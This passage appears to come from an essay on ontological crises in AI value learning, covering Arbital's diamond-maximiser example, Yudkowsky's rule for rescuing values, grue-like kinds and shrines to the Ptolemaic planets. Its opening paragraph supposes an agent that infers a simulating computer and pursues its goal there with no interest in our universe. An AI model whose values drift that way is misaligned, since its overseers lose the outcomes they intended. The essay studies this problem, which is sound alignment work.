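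Never letting the agent change its kinds might not prevent this. Arbital describes an agent that can only believe in universes made of indivisible atoms but still sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the agent false readings. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer and have no interest in ours.

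*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a system could learn all our concepts from a limited set of answers to factual questions. If some of those concepts depend on our values, where did the information about our values come from? The answers didn't contain it. Perhaps the system generalises from examples as people do, and so draws boundaries where we would, but we can't assume this of a system whose kinds cut across ours.

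People can value kinds that aren't projectible, and an AI can sometimes respect those values if it knows only the kind's extension. A woman might want to keep everything that belonged to her grandmother, which includes a clock, a thimble and a letter. A robot that clears out the house can respect her wishes if it has a list of these things. It needs projectible kinds for other purposes, such as predicting which objects will break if it drops them, but "grandmother's things" needn't be one of them.

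A list of the grandmother's things works only because nothing new can join them. An AI system that changes the world needs a definition that is also right about things that don't exist yet. Today, a system told to protect creatures with kidneys will also protect every creature with a heart. But if the system can engineer new animals, it might make one with a heart and no kidneys, and it would have no reason to protect that animal. The extension has to be correct in every situation the system could bring about, not just the present one.

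The machine needs to share our sense of which kinds are worth projecting if it learns the value from examples, but not if we can give it a definition. The farmer's labels fit "ripe", but they also fit a kind like "grue", which contains fruit that is ripe and picked before next May, or unripe and picked later. A machine with different kinds might not ignore this second kind as people do, and the farmer couldn't correct the mistake until May.

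### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a rule for when people discover that something they value isn't what they thought it was. If X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then showed that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks people should conclude that warmth is real and consists of moving particles, and go on valuing it, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth.

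He makes an exception for values that grew out of a mistaken theory. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have decided that they valued caloric. After learning that it doesn't exist, they needn't look for the most similar fluid. They can go back to the feelings about warmth they had before they heard the theory, and attach those to the motion of particles.

Yudkowsky admits that consistency doesn't require any of this. A person who stops caring about warmth altogether is just as consistent as one who values the motion of particles. He argues instead that people who haven't made up their minds would rather keep their values than end up caring about nothing. This probably persuades most people, though someone who has already given up the value has no reason to take it back.

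A more serious objection is that the rule gives little help when kinds cross-cut. It works for heat because the old kind corresponds fairly exactly to one new kind. Yudkowsky considers people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of a fireplace as one thing, and concedes that it is less obvious how that value should carry over. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers on the subject usually choose examples where the resolution people would want is moderately obvious.

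The planets are a less obvious case. Suppose a city in Ptolemy's time has a shrine to each of the seven planets, which then included the sun and the moon. When the citizens accept Copernicus's theory, they could close the shrines to the sun and moon and build one for the earth, or they could keep all seven. Under Yudkowsky's rule they shouldn't demolish everything, but the rule doesn't settle which shrines to keep, because "planet" didn't turn out to consist of something else. They might ask why they honoured the planets. If they were moved by lights that wander across the night and day sky, they should keep the seven. If they thought of the planets as great bodies that circle the centre of the universe, the Copernican list is closer to what they had in mind.

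People who valued the planets as Ptolemaic astronomy defined them don't have to change their values when they accept Copernican astronomy, since they can still define the old kind by listing the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. But they have to decide whether they still care about those seven bodies as a group.

An AI system that found something similar about a human value could ask people what they want instead of deciding for them. But Arbital points out that the system would first have to identify the people in its new model. If its instructions describe its programmers as made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same difficulty identifying programmers as it had identifying diamond.
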